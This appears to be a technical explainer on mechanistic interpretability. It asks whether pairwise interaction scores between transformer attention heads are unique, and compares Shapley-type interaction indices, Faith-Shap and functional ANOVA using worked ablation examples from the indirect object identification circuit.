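# Are interaction scores between transformer components unique, or artifacts of the chosen decomposition?

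## What an interaction score between components measures

An interaction score measures how far the joint effect of two parts of a neural network departs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that switching off one part of a model lowers its performance by 2 points and switching off another lowers it by 3. If switching off both lowers it by 5, the effects add up and the interaction is zero. If switching off both lowers it by 9 points, or by only 3, the two parts interact. Interaction scores are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a trained model produce a given behaviour, and how. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

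Researchers want interaction scores because ranking components one at a time misses mechanisms that depend on several components together. The scores are hard to interpret because an analyst has to make several decisions before computing them, and researchers disagree about how much of a score describes the model and how much reflects those decisions.

### Transformers, components and ablation

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any position is a running sum of what the earlier layers contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

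Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and copies a transformed version of the information at that position, scaled by the weight. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one number for each possible next token, with higher logits for more probable tokens. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that remains a standard test case because it is small, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

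A component is any part that an analyst can switch off or replace, usually an attention head or an MLP layer. Some researchers use finer-grained components, the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Others use the connections between parts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a search that tests the edges of the model's computational graph one at a time.

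Ablation switches a component off by replacing its output with a stand-in value, called the baseline, and then running the rest of the model. The simplest baseline is zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the component's average output over a set of reference sentences, because zero is arbitrary and later layers may depend on the usual average being there.

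The direct contributions of components would add if the output were a linear function of the residual stream, but later layers transform what earlier ones wrote nonlinearly. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) analyze the interaction between one component and the rest of the model. The interaction they define is zero when the output is an affine function (linear plus a constant) of the stream that the component writes to. Otherwise, three quantities limit its size: how far the change of input moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the output curves in between.

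### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence on interactions comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

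The heads divide the work roughly as follows.

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it. Induction heads, acting at the second "John", use that information to find the same place, and so produce a similar signal by another route.
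- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads give to "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The circuit also contains negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name, and backup name movers. Wang and colleagues found the backups when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over most of the copying, including several that contribute little while the name movers are intact.

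### From ablations to a score

To turn such experiments into a score, the analyst chooses a set of components and defines a value function v. For any subset S, v(S) is the measured output, usually averaged over many prompts, when the components in S are intact and the rest are set to their baseline values. The notation comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is what a coalition S of players can earn.

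Suppose the logit difference is 0 when neither head A nor head B is intact, 2 when only A is, 1 when only B is, and 5 when both are. Separately, the heads contribute 2 + 1 = 3, so their interaction is 5 − 3 = 2. The interaction is also the change in A's contribution when B is present: A adds 2 without B and 4 with it. Likewise, B adds 1 without A and 3 with it, which is again a difference of 2.

With more than two components, the test also needs a context T, the set of other components left intact while the analyst tests the pair. The pair difference is then

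Δij(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) calls this a discrete derivative. It is positive when the presence of i raises what j adds to T, and negative when i lowers that amount.

The pair difference can change from one context to another. Suppose we add a third head, C, to the example. C alone gives 1, A with C gives 3, B with C gives 2, and all three give 4. Without C, the pair difference of A and B is still 2, but with C intact it is 4 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 0. Both results are correct, so whether A and B interact here depends on whether C is intact.

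Möbius coefficients keep track of this. The coefficient a(S) is the part of the output due to the set S as a whole and to none of its subsets:

a(S) = the sum, over all subsets R of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × v(R).

Here a(A) = 2, a(B) = 1 and a(C) = 1. The pair A and B has a coefficient of 2, the other two pairs have 0, and the triple has −2. All these coefficients add up to 4, the output with all three heads intact. In general, the pair difference in context T equals the pair's Möbius coefficient plus the coefficients of all larger sets formed by adding members of T to the pair. The difference for A and B fell from 2 to 0 when C was added to the context because the sum then included the triple's −2.

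Game theorists also call a(S) the Harsanyi dividend. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that the coefficients are the only numbers that exactly rebuild v when summed over the subsets of each set. So a given value function has exactly one set of Möbius coefficients. Ten heads have 1,024 coefficients, one per subset, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have more than 10^43. Nobody can measure or read that many, which is why people want a single score per pair.

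### AND pairs, OR pairs and the sign of a score

Two idealised cases show what the sign means. In an AND pair, the output is 1 only if both heads are intact, so the pair difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. In an OR pair, either head suffices, so the difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive difference is usually called synergy and a negative one redundancy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections in transformer circuits into AND gates, OR gates and a third type, the ADDER, whose inputs are summed. They find that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths for different functions that are all necessary.

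Testing one component at a time can miss either an AND pair or an OR pair, depending on whether the analyst starts from the intact model or a corrupted one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why. In an otherwise intact model, corrupting one input of an AND gate destroys the output, so both inputs show up as important. Corrupting one input of an OR gate has no effect because the other input still suffices. If the analyst instead starts from a fully corrupted model and restores one input at a time, the OR inputs show up and the AND inputs do not. The pair difference uses all four measurements, so it can distinguish AND from OR.

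There is a trap in the labels, however. Most experimenters start from the intact model and remove things. They measure the damage from ablating i, the damage from ablating j, and the damage from ablating both, and report the excess of the joint damage over the sum. Let N be the full set of components and T everything except i and j. Then

excess damage = [v(N) − v(T)] − [v(N) − v(T with j)] − [v(N) − v(T with i)]
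= −v(N) + v(T with i) + v(T with j) − v(T)
= −Δij(T).

The excess damage is the negative of the pair difference in the full model. An AND pair, which is synergistic when measured by adding heads, therefore shows less joint damage than the sum of the two individual damages, because removing either head already does all the damage. An OR pair shows more joint damage than that sum.

| Pair | Output with neither, one, both | Pair difference | Damage from removing one, both | Excess damage |
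|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1 | −1 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1, 2 | 0 |

The IOI backup heads are a real example. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured an intact logit difference of 2.57 on their prompts. Ablating the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and ablating all eleven lowered it by 1.30. If each group is treated as one component, the excess damage is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, so the pair difference is −0.72. The backup heads therefore look redundant when added, even though the damage from removing them is superadditive.

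Published papers use "redundancy" both for joint damage that exceeds the sum of the individual effects and for joint damage that falls short of it. Gong and colleagues describe the name movers and their backups as a redundant module, although the joint damage is nearly twice the sum of the single-head effects. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, labels positive excess damage as coupling and negative excess damage as redundancy. Its clearest result is for AlphaMed-8B, where ablating attention heads together with selected parts of the MLP layers has a joint effect about 24% below the sum, which is labeled redundancy. Both uses make some sense, because the damages overlap in an AND pair and the functions overlap in an OR pair. But a reader who applies one paper's meaning to the other gets the mechanism backwards. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space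 Ablation* (2026) avoids the confusion by writing the minus sign into its equations.

Interaction results with opposite signs can agree once one accounts for whether heads were added or removed. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measured every subset of ten IOI heads and scored interactions by adding heads. For pairs made of the induction head and an S-inhibition head, the largest positive pair difference in any context averaged 0.383 and the largest negative one 0.003. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored interactions by removing heads, and found negative excess damage for all 36 pairs that join an S-inhibition head to a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. Both results fit a serial chain in which S-inhibition heads pass on a signal that earlier heads produce. The duplicate-token and induction heads in Aghilar and colleagues'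 set, which detect the same repetition by different routes, were redundant, at 0.226.

The sign of the pair difference does not identify a mechanism. Negative name mover 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is ablated. The pair difference is therefore about −0.63. An OR pair also has a negative difference, but these two heads do not substitute for each other. The difference is negative here because 10.7's reduction of the logit difference depends partly on 8.6.

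Removing a pair from the intact model measures its interaction with all other components present, whereas the Möbius coefficient a({i, j}) measures it with all others absent. If the model has only two components, the two scores differ only in sign. With three, they can also differ in magnitude. In the example with head C, the excess damage from removing A and B is 0, while their Möbius coefficient is 2. Flipping the sign of a published removal score therefore recovers the pair difference only for the context in which all other components are present. For triples, the sign does not flip, because switching from adding components to removing them changes the sign only for sets of even size.

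### Four choices behind every score

Four choices lie behind any single number for a pair: the parts, the baseline, the output measure, and the averaging over contexts.

The choice of parts determines which interactions can be measured. Scoring the eight backups as one group gives a clear negative pair difference, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the backups one at a time against the name movers and found that they behave differently. The effect of head 10.2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed, while the effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which behave much like name movers, change by at most 0.02. The number of parts also matters because it changes what "everything else absent" means. When Aghilar and colleagues extended their analysis from ten heads to 26, the gain from restoring head 8.6 alone dropped from 0.467 to 0.017.

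The baseline is the value that replaces a removed component's output. Common baselines are zeros, averages and activations from another input. When Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages, the logit difference fell by 5%. When Gong and colleagues replaced them with zeros, using different prompts, it fell by 11%.

The score also depends on how the output is measured. Suppose two heads are perfectly additive in logits: the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 0 with neither head, 2 with either one and 4 with both. Converted into the probability of choosing "Mary" over "John", the four values become 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. The same two heads now have a pair difference of about −0.28 and look redundant, because probability, unlike the logit difference, has a ceiling. Other measures can change what the sign means. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of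 Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses an information-based value function, under which the Möbius coefficient of a pair of heads equals their mutual information (how much one head's state reveals about the other's). Mutual information is never negative, so neither is the coefficient, and the paper interprets large positive values as redundancy.

An interaction index is a rule for averaging the pair differences from many contexts into one score. A pair among ten heads has 256 contexts. The example with head C has only two, and they already allow a score of 2 (C absent), 0 (C present) or 1 (the plain mean). The literature has several indices, which weight contexts differently. Aghilar and colleagues do not average but report the largest positive and the largest negative value separately, so a single pair of heads can have both a positive and a negative score.

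The parts, baseline and output measure together determine v, and v determines every pair difference and every Möbius coefficient. Two questions remain. The first is whether the score is unique once all four choices are made, or whether two reasonable rules can still assign the same pair different numbers from the same measurements. The second is whether anything determines the four choices themselves, such as a principle that every sound score must satisfy, the data the model runs on, or the purpose of the analysis.

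## The case that axioms fix a unique score

Game theorists typically choose among averaging rules by listing properties that any reasonable score should have, called axioms, and proving that exactly one rule has all of them. If nobody can reasonably reject the axioms, the analyst has to use that rule. The argument takes the value function v as given, so it can settle only how to average over contexts. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) points out that methods which satisfy the same axioms can still contradict each other in practice.

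### One score per component

This approach is modeled on a theorem that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It concerns scores for single components and rests on four axioms.

- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Averaging v over prompts and then scoring therefore gives the same result as scoring each prompt and then averaging.
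- Symmetry: if swapping two components never changes the output, they get the same score.
- Dummy: a component that never changes the output scores 0.
- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the output of the intact model and the output with every component ablated.

To see why only one rule satisfies all four, take an AND game on a set T, where the output is 1 if every member of T is intact and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, components outside T score 0. By symmetry the members of T all score the same, and by efficiency their scores sum to 1, so each scores 1/|T|. Every value function is a sum of AND games, each multiplied by the Möbius coefficient of its set, so linearity settles all other cases:

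Shapley value of i = the sum, over all sets T containing i, of a(T) / |T|.

In the earlier example with heads A, B and C, the coefficients were 2, 1 and 1 for the single heads, 2 for the pair A and B, and −2 for the triple. Head A's Shapley value is 2 + 2/2 − 2/3 = 7/3. Head B's is 4/3 and head C's is 1/3, and the three values sum to 4, the output with all heads intact.

The efficiency axiom can be replaced with 2-efficiency, which requires that when two components are merged into one block, the block's score equals the sum of theirs. Together with linearity, symmetry and dummy, 2-efficiency leaves only the Banzhaf value, which is the plain average of what a component adds over all contexts. In an AND game on three heads, each head has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. Merging two of them gives a two-way AND in which the block scores 1/2, as 2-efficiency requires. Under the Shapley value, the two heads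 score 1/3 each, for a total of 2/3, but the block scores 1/2, so a group's score depends on whether the analyst counts it as one part or two. However, the three Banzhaf values sum to only 3/4 instead of 1, which violates efficiency. No rule can satisfy both versions of efficiency along with the other axioms, because each version leaves a single rule and the two rules differ.

Shapley's theorem also assumes that a component is either present or absent. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) discusses integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's gradient as all inputs move together from the baseline to their actual values. It satisfies continuous versions of the same four axioms, yet it can disagree with the Shapley value. If the output is x¹⁰⁰y and both inputs go from 0 to 2, the Shapley value splits the credit equally, while integrated gradients assigns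 100/101 of it to x. Ordinary ablation experiments record the output only with each component present or absent, so Shapley's result holds in full for them.

### One score for every set

An analyst can also score every set of components. If the scores of all the subsets of S must add up to v(S) for every set S, the Möbius coefficients are the only solution, because each set, taken in order of size, adds one equation and one new unknown, its own score.

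Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reach the same coefficients without assuming that the scores rebuild v on every subset. They require efficiency only for the full set, the dummy axiom, a weak form of linearity, and a "baseline test", under which S scores 0 if the output stays constant whenever everything outside S is at its baseline. The baseline test and weak linearity together imply that the score of S depends only on how the model behaves with everything outside S at baseline. Efficiency then fixes the scores of single components, then those of pairs, and so on. The theorem covers continuous inputs as well as components that are either on or off.

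The result depends on choosing the fully ablated model as the baseline. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal show this with two theorems in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. One uses an axiom that the score of a set S must not depend on anything outside S, and it singles out the Möbius coefficients. The other instead requires S to be measured with all components outside S present, and it singles out a different index. For a pair of heads, this second index is the pair difference in the intact model, which is the negative of the excess damage that most ablation studies report. Researchers who start from the intact model therefore have a uniqueness theorem too. Each full list of scores can be computed from the other, but the two scores for a given pair may differ.

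### Why the four axioms do not fix pair scores

Most analysts want scores for single components and pairs but nothing larger, which falls between these extremes. Tsai and colleagues state the four axioms in a form that covers this case. Linearity is unchanged. Interaction symmetry requires that if i and j are interchangeable, replacing i with j in a set leaves the set's score the same. Interaction dummy requires that every set containing a component with no effect scores 0. Interaction efficiency requires that the scores of all non-empty sets up to the maximum order sum to v(N) − v(∅).

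Consider again an AND game on three heads, now with a maximum order of two. The only non-zero Möbius coefficient is 1, for the triple, and the index has no place to put it. By symmetry the three single heads share one score s, and the three pairs share one score p. No head is a dummy. Efficiency gives

3s + 3p = 1.

Any value of p satisfies this equation if s = 1/3 − p. Linearity does not narrow the choice, because it only extends the scores of AND games to other value functions. In general, symmetry reduces a large AND game to one unknown score for each set size, up to the maximum order, and efficiency gives one equation. A maximum order of one leaves one unknown and one equation, which is why the Shapley value is unique.

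Two published indices satisfy all four axioms but give these heads different scores. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3 and each single head 0, while Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/2 and each single head −1/6. Both sets of scores sum to 1. The four axioms therefore do not determine how strongly two of these heads interact, even if the analyst measures every subset without error.

The four axioms do not fix a unique score even for a two-way AND, because they allow part of the joint effect to go to the single heads. A version of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's baseline test rules that out by requiring the effect of any set within the maximum order to go entirely to that set. The test does not determine the score for the three-way AND, and theorists have proposed several alternatives for a fifth requirement to make that score unique.

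### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

Owen defined the oldest interaction score for pairs in 1972, and according to Fujimoto and colleagues, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Grabisch extended it to larger sets. It had no axiomatic basis until 1999, when Grabisch and Roubens gave it one.

Their extra requirement, the recursive axiom, says that the interaction of i and j must equal i's individual score in a model where j is always intact minus its individual score in a model where j is always ablated. An experimenter might make a similar comparison anyway. In the three-way AND, if head 3 is always intact, the other two heads form a two-way AND and head 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2. If head 3 is always ablated, the output is always 0, so head 1's score is 0. The interaction of heads 1 and 3 is therefore 1/2.

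Applying the axiom repeatedly extends the scores from single components to pairs, triples and so on. Grabisch and Roubens proved that if the single scores also satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and ordinary efficiency, the only possible result is the Shapley interaction index. For n components, its score for a pair is

the sum, over all contexts T, of Δij(T) / [(n − 1) × (n − 2 choose |T|)],

where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The index first averages the pair difference over all contexts of the same size, and then averages over the sizes. If 2-efficiency replaces efficiency, the theorem leaves the Banzhaf interaction index, which gives every context the same weight:

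the sum, over all contexts T, of Δij(T) / 2^(n − 2).

Neither index satisfies interaction efficiency. In the three-way AND, the Shapley interaction index gives each single head a score of 1/3. These three scores already sum to the whole output, and the three pairs add another 3/2 in total.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) keeps interaction efficiency but replaces the recursive axiom with the interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, a set S scores zero in an AND game on T if S is strictly inside T and smaller than the maximum order k. The axiom is meant to ensure that a score below the top order reflects only interactions of exactly that size. The index assigns the effects of sets larger than k to the sets of size k.

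The five axioms leave one index. Below the top order, the score of S is its Möbius coefficient a(S). At the top order with k = 2, the score of a pair is

(2/n) × the sum, over all contexts T, of Δij(T) / (n − 1 choose |T|).

In the three-way AND, the axiom sets each single head's score to 0, efficiency makes the three pair scores sum to 1, and symmetry makes each pair score 1/3.

The Shapley-Taylor index and the Shapley interaction index can both be described using random orderings, which explains why they give 1/3 and 1/2. For Shapley-Taylor, the analyst puts all heads in a random order and measures the pair difference with only the heads that come before both members of the pair present. In the three-way AND, the difference is 1 if the third head comes first, which happens one time in three, and 0 otherwise. For the Shapley interaction index, the analyst orders the pair as a single item,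 so the third head comes first half the time.

### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues start from a different property of the Shapley value. If an analyst approximates v(S) by adding up one number for each member of S, the Shapley values are the numbers that give the smallest squared error under a particular weighting of the subsets. Faith-Shap extends the fit to pairs or larger sets. It chooses scores E to minimise

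the sum, over all subsets S, of μ(S) × [v(S) − the sum of E(R) over all R inside S with |R| ≤ k]²,

where μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / [(n choose |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]. The fit must be exact for the empty set and for the full set, which guarantees interaction efficiency.

The three-way AND can be solved by hand. Every subset of one or two heads has the same weight and an output of 0. The approximation predicts s for one head and 2s + p for two. Efficiency gives p = 1/3 − s, so the prediction for two heads is s + 1/3, and the fit minimises s² + (s + 1/3)². The minimum is at s = −1/6, which gives p = 1/2.

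For a maximum order of two, the general closed formula sets a pair's score to its Möbius coefficient plus the sum of 6a(T) / [|T|(|T| + 1)] over every larger set T that contains the pair. A single component's score is its coefficient minus the sum of 2(|T| − 2)a(T) / [|T|(|T| + 1)] over every set T of three or more components that contains it. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index that satisfies the four axioms and also solves a weighted fitting problem of this kind.

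### Other ways to share out large interactions

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) modifies the Shapley interaction index so that its scores sum to v(N) − v(∅). The resulting n-Shapley values, where n is the maximum order, keep the index's scores for sets of size n and correct the scores for smaller sets. When n is two, the correction subtracts half of each pair's score from the Shapley value of each member. In the three-way AND, a single head gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, the same as under Faith-Shap. The two indices differ in a four-head AND, where n-Shapley gives 1/3 per pair and −1/4 per head, and Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5.

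Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat each index as a rule for distributing the Möbius coefficients of large sets among smaller ones, which makes new indices easy to invent. Their augmented recursive Shapley index keeps the coefficients of sets within the maximum order and divides the others by applying the Shapley value repeatedly. In the three-way AND, it divides the effect into three shares and each share into three again, so each head gets 1/9 and each pair gets 2/9.

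| Index, maximum order two | Score per pair | Score per head | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2 | 1/4 | 9/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1 |
| n-Shapley | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1 |
| Augmented recursive Shapley | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1 |

The pair scores of the first four indices are weighted averages of the same pair differences. Suppose each component outside the pair is intact with probability x, independently of the others, and let D(x) be the expected pair difference. The Shapley interaction index averages D(x) evenly over all x from 0 to 1, and the Banzhaf interaction index equals D(1/2). With a maximum order of two, Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − x), which gives more weight to heavily ablated models, while Faith-Shap uses 6x(1 − x), which gives more weight to half-ablated ones. In the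 three-way AND, D(x) is x, and these weights give the scores in the table. The weights are non-negative, so if a pair difference has the same sign in every context, all four scores have that sign.

### Which extra requirement is reasonable

Tsai and colleagues argue that the extra axioms behind the older indices are less natural than the original four. In the journal version, they instead call these axioms "possibly stringent." They see the recursive axiom mainly as a way to extend uniqueness from single components to sets, and object that adopting it means giving up interaction efficiency. They also point out that the resulting index gives a pair the same score regardless of the maximum order.

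Fujimoto and colleagues had already addressed part of this complaint. They too found the recursive axiom technical, and showed that a more readable one can replace it. A group of components is a partnership if its members have no effect until all of them are present. Such a group behaves like a single component, so the new axiom makes its interaction score equal to the score of the merged component. In the three-way AND, heads 1 and 2 are a partnership. Merging them leaves a two-way AND in which the merged head has a Shapley value of 1/2, so the pair must also score 1/2. But the same paper contains another plausible axiom, under which a partnership's score is any one member's score times a fixed multiple that depends only on the partnership's size. That axiom leads to the chaining interaction index, which gives each pair 2/3.

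The loss of interaction efficiency matters if the scores are meant to be shares of the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that in an AND game on n features, the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index sum to n/2, although the output is only 1. They also consider a function in which three features each add 1 on their own and their product has coefficient c. n-Shapley computes main effects by subtracting the pair scores from the Shapley values, which makes each main effect 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which does not follow from its own definition.) When c exceeds 6, the main effects are negative even though each feature adds 1 on its own.

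A defender of the index can reply that a pair score measures how much one component's score changes when the other is present. It was never meant as a share of the output, which the single scores already divide. The same reply applies to another of Dhamdhere and colleagues' examples, a majority vote of three features. The Shapley interaction index gives 0 to every pair and −2 to the triple, which they find unintuitive. Both scores follow from the pair difference, which is +1 if the third feature is absent and −1 if it is present. The pair score is the average of these values, and the triple score is the change from the first to the second. This reply seems sufficient for a researcher who wants to know whether two heads depend on each other and has no total to divide.

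Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor scores below the top order are based only on the empty context. They illustrate this with a task for 11 people. One person alone earns nothing. A larger group earns 1 per member, minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because people sometimes fail to cooperate. Each pair should therefore have an interaction of about −0.1. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, since nobody earns anything alone, and then divides the full group's earnings of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, so every pair gets +0.1, which has the wrong sign. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair.

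Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that scores at the top order absorb the effects of larger sets, and note that the problem shrinks as the maximum order rises. The zeros for individuals also correctly describe people working alone. The objection is still serious for transformers. Under Shapley-Taylor with a maximum order of two, a single head's score is the gain from restoring it while every other head in the set is ablated. For S-inhibition head 8.6, that gain almost disappears when the set grows from 10 heads to 26. Because the score depends entirely on behavior with the other heads ablated, it is a poor guide to what the head does in normal operation.

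Faith-Shap also relies on a fifth condition, as the indices based on the recursive and interaction distribution axioms do. It requires scores to solve a fitting problem, which does not determine the weighting by itself. Tsai and colleagues show that even with linearity, symmetry and dummy, two free parameters remain among the finite weightings. Adding 2-efficiency leads to equal weights and a different index, Faith-Banzhaf. Faith-Shap also violates the monotonicity axiom that Fujimoto and colleagues use, under which a component that never lowers the output cannot have a negative score. In the three-way AND, restoring a head never lowers the output, yet each head scores −1/6.

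Tsai and colleagues' approach can defend the negative score by reading the scores together as a prediction of the output. For two intact heads, the Faith-Shap scores add up to 1/6 and the Shapley-Taylor scores add up to 1/3, while the true output is 0. Over all subsets with one or two heads, the squared error of Faith-Shap is half that of Shapley-Taylor. This is a good reason to accept the negative score for someone who wants to predict the results of ablations the experimenter has not run, but not for someone who wants to know whether a head helps or hurts.

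Another argument for Faith-Shap is that it may take fewer model evaluations to estimate. On short film reviews classified by the language model BERT, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 evaluations to estimate it to a set accuracy, compared with about 2,780 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. They estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two from random orderings, so part of the gap may come from the estimators.

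Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, because different combinations of sensible axioms each lead to a unique index. They suggest that a rule like Shapley-Taylor's suits a search for strong interactions of exactly the largest size scored, while rules that spread large effects over all smaller sets suit an analyst who cares about every size. If they are right, axioms alone won't pick the index, but an analyst can still use them to see what follows from wanting a particular property.

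### When the extra requirement does not matter

The indices that satisfy interaction efficiency disagree when some interactions involve more components than the maximum order allows. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that without such interactions, n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all equal the Möbius coefficients. For the three-way AND, all three indices give 1 to the triple and 0 to everything else once the maximum order is raised to three. This agreement is the strongest point in favour of the axiomatic view, because analysts who choose different fifth axioms still get the same scores whenever the maximum order covers the model's largest interaction.

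In the other direction, *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves that Faith-Shap of order k is reliable for testing every hypothesis about a class of functions only if the class has no interactions among more than k inputs. Otherwise, Faith-Shap mixes the effects of larger interactions into the scores of smaller ones. In the example with heads A, B and C, the triple's coefficient of −2 is enough to make the score of A and B 4/3 under Shapley-Taylor but 1 under Faith-Shap.

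The compute required grows quickly with the maximum order. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. An analyst who scores only the pairs assumes that the coefficients for larger sets are small. This assumption doesn't follow from the axioms, so the analyst has to check it by measuring larger sets.

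## The case that functional ANOVA gives the natural decomposition

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) rewrites a function of several inputs as a constant, plus one term per input, one per pair of inputs, and so on. The analyst computes each term by averaging over a probability distribution of the inputs, and doesn't need axioms about fair shares. Giles Hooker, who extended the method to dependent inputs in 2007, calls the result a "natural representation" of a function. The main arguments for the method are that the distribution can come from data instead of the analyst, and that each term contains only what the terms with fewer inputs leave unexplained.

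### Subtracting averages

In the earlier example with two heads, the logit difference was 0 with neither head intact, 2 with only head A, 1 with only head B, and 5 with both. Suppose each head is intact half the time, independently of the other. The decomposition then takes three steps.

1. The constant is the average output, (0 + 2 + 1 + 5)/4 = 2.
2. The term for A is the average output given A's state, minus the constant. The average is 3.5 with A intact and 0.5 with A ablated, so the term is +1.5 or −1.5. The term for B is +1 or −1.
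3. The pair term is whatever remains. With both heads intact it is 5 − 2 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. It is also 0.5 with both ablated, and −0.5 with exactly one intact.

With more inputs, there are also terms for triples and larger sets. The term for a set S is the output averaged over all inputs outside S, minus the terms of every smaller set inside S. Each term is a function of the values of the inputs in S, so the number a pair gets depends on the values of its two inputs.

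A decomposition needs some condition to make its terms unique. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) points out that without one, an analyst can change the individual terms without changing their sum, for instance by adding 1 to A's term and subtracting 1 from the constant. Standard functional ANOVA requires every term to average to zero over each of its own inputs, which makes the terms unique.

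Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1948 that, for independent inputs, the terms are also orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to zero. Their variances therefore sum to the variance of the output. In the example, the four outputs have a variance of 3.5, of which A contributes 2.25, B contributes 1 and their interaction contributes 0.25, or about 7%.

Orthogonality also keeps pair scores from changing with the maximum interaction order, as they can with the axiom-based indices. When the inputs are independent, the ANOVA terms up to pairs form the best pairwise approximation in mean squared error, and adding triples leaves the pair terms unchanged.

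### Three ways to average over dependent inputs

There are several ways to average over the inputs outside S if the inputs depend on each other. Fumagalli and colleagues define three versions of functional ANOVA.

- The baseline version sets the inputs outside S to fixed values.
- The marginal version draws them jointly from the data, regardless of the values of the inputs in S.
- The conditional version draws them only from cases in which the inputs in S have their current values.

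Zero and mean ablation resemble the baseline version, while resample ablation, which uses activations from other prompts, resembles the marginal one.

Each version of functional ANOVA defines a value function v at a given input x, where v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S keep their values. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the ANOVA terms at x are the Möbius coefficients of this v. Functional ANOVA is therefore a way to construct the value function that the axiomatic approach takes as given, not an alternative to the Möbius coefficients.

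The choice of version matters even for a function with no interaction at all. Take F = x1 + x2, where the inputs are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and consider the point (1, 1). In the marginal version, fixing one input at 1 leaves the other with an average of 0. The four values of v are therefore 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the pair term is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The baseline version with a baseline of zero gives the same result. In the conditional version, however, learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected value of x2 to 0.5. The four values become 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and the pair term is

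2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = −1.

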